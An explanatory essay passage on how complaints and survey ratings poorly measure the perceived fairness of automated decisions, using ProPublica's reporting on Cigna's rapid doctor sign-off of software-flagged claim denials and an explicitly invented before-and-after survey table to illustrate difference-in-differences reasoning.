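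The study defines legitimacy by whether people are willing to express discontent with a decision, but its main result concerns whether they find the decision reasonable. People who find a red code unreasonable might keep quiet because the official who approved it could retaliate, or they might complain because an official is involved and arguing with a model would be pointless. Human involvement could therefore make people more dissatisfied while making them complain either more or less. The number of complaints about a system is a poor guide to how fair people think it is, especially where complaining is dangerous.

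### Claims denied in 1.2 seconds

Complaints can also be misleading in safer places, as a case from American health insurance shows. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the insurer Cigna checked claims with software that compared each treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered it appropriate. The software flagged any mismatch, and a company doctor then signed the denial. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing off 50 cases took about ten seconds and did not involve opening any patient files.

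Cigna disputed the report. It described the software as a simple tool that speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures, and said nobody went without treatment, since the review happened afterwards. But a patient whose claim was denied could still receive a bill.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023, arguing that their insurance plans required a medical director, not an algorithm, to decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed. A ruling at that stage takes the patients' allegations as true, so it doesn't settle whether the doctors' review was adequate. Since January 2025, California law has required a licensed professional to consider the patient's own medical history before a health insurer denies care as unnecessary. Requiring only a doctor's signature would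 not have changed Cigna's process, because doctors were already signing its denials.

According to ProPublica, Cigna estimated in an internal document that only about 5% of patients would appeal a denial. The other 95% could still consider the denial unfair, because some would not know they could appeal and others would pay a small bill to avoid the trouble. Few could have suspected from the denial alone that the review was only a token one.

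#### What a scandal can measure

The publicity told people how the claims were handled, so it might seem to offer a natural experiment. The following invented survey results show how insurance customers might have rated the fairness of claim decisions on a seven-point scale before and after the report.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna's customers | 4.6 | 3.7 | −0.9 |
| Other insurers' customers | 4.6 | 4.4 | −0.2 |

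Subtracting one change from the other gives an estimated effect of −0.7 points. The subtraction removes anything that affected all customers equally, such as a general rise in anger at health insurers. If the report also made other customers suspect their own insurers of the same practice, the true effect on Cigna's customers would be somewhat larger.

The 0.7 points would be an effect of the scandal, but not necessarily of the reviewers' speed. Readers also learned that software had picked out the claims, that the company saved money by denying them, that it expected few appeals, and that sick people had received the bills. Any of these could make an insurer seem unfair. The survey can't isolate the effect of the reviewers' speed because no customers heard the same story with a doctor who spent ten minutes on each claim.

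The reaction to a scandal like Cigna's cannot show whether token review seems fairer or less fair than full automation, because no customers heard the same story with no doctor involved. The report changed what people believed from "a doctor examined my claim" to "a doctor barely looked at it", so a fall in ratings would include disappointment at a broken promise. An insurer that openly let its software deny claims might have provoked less anger, because it had not promised a doctor's review, or more, because it had not even employed a doctor.
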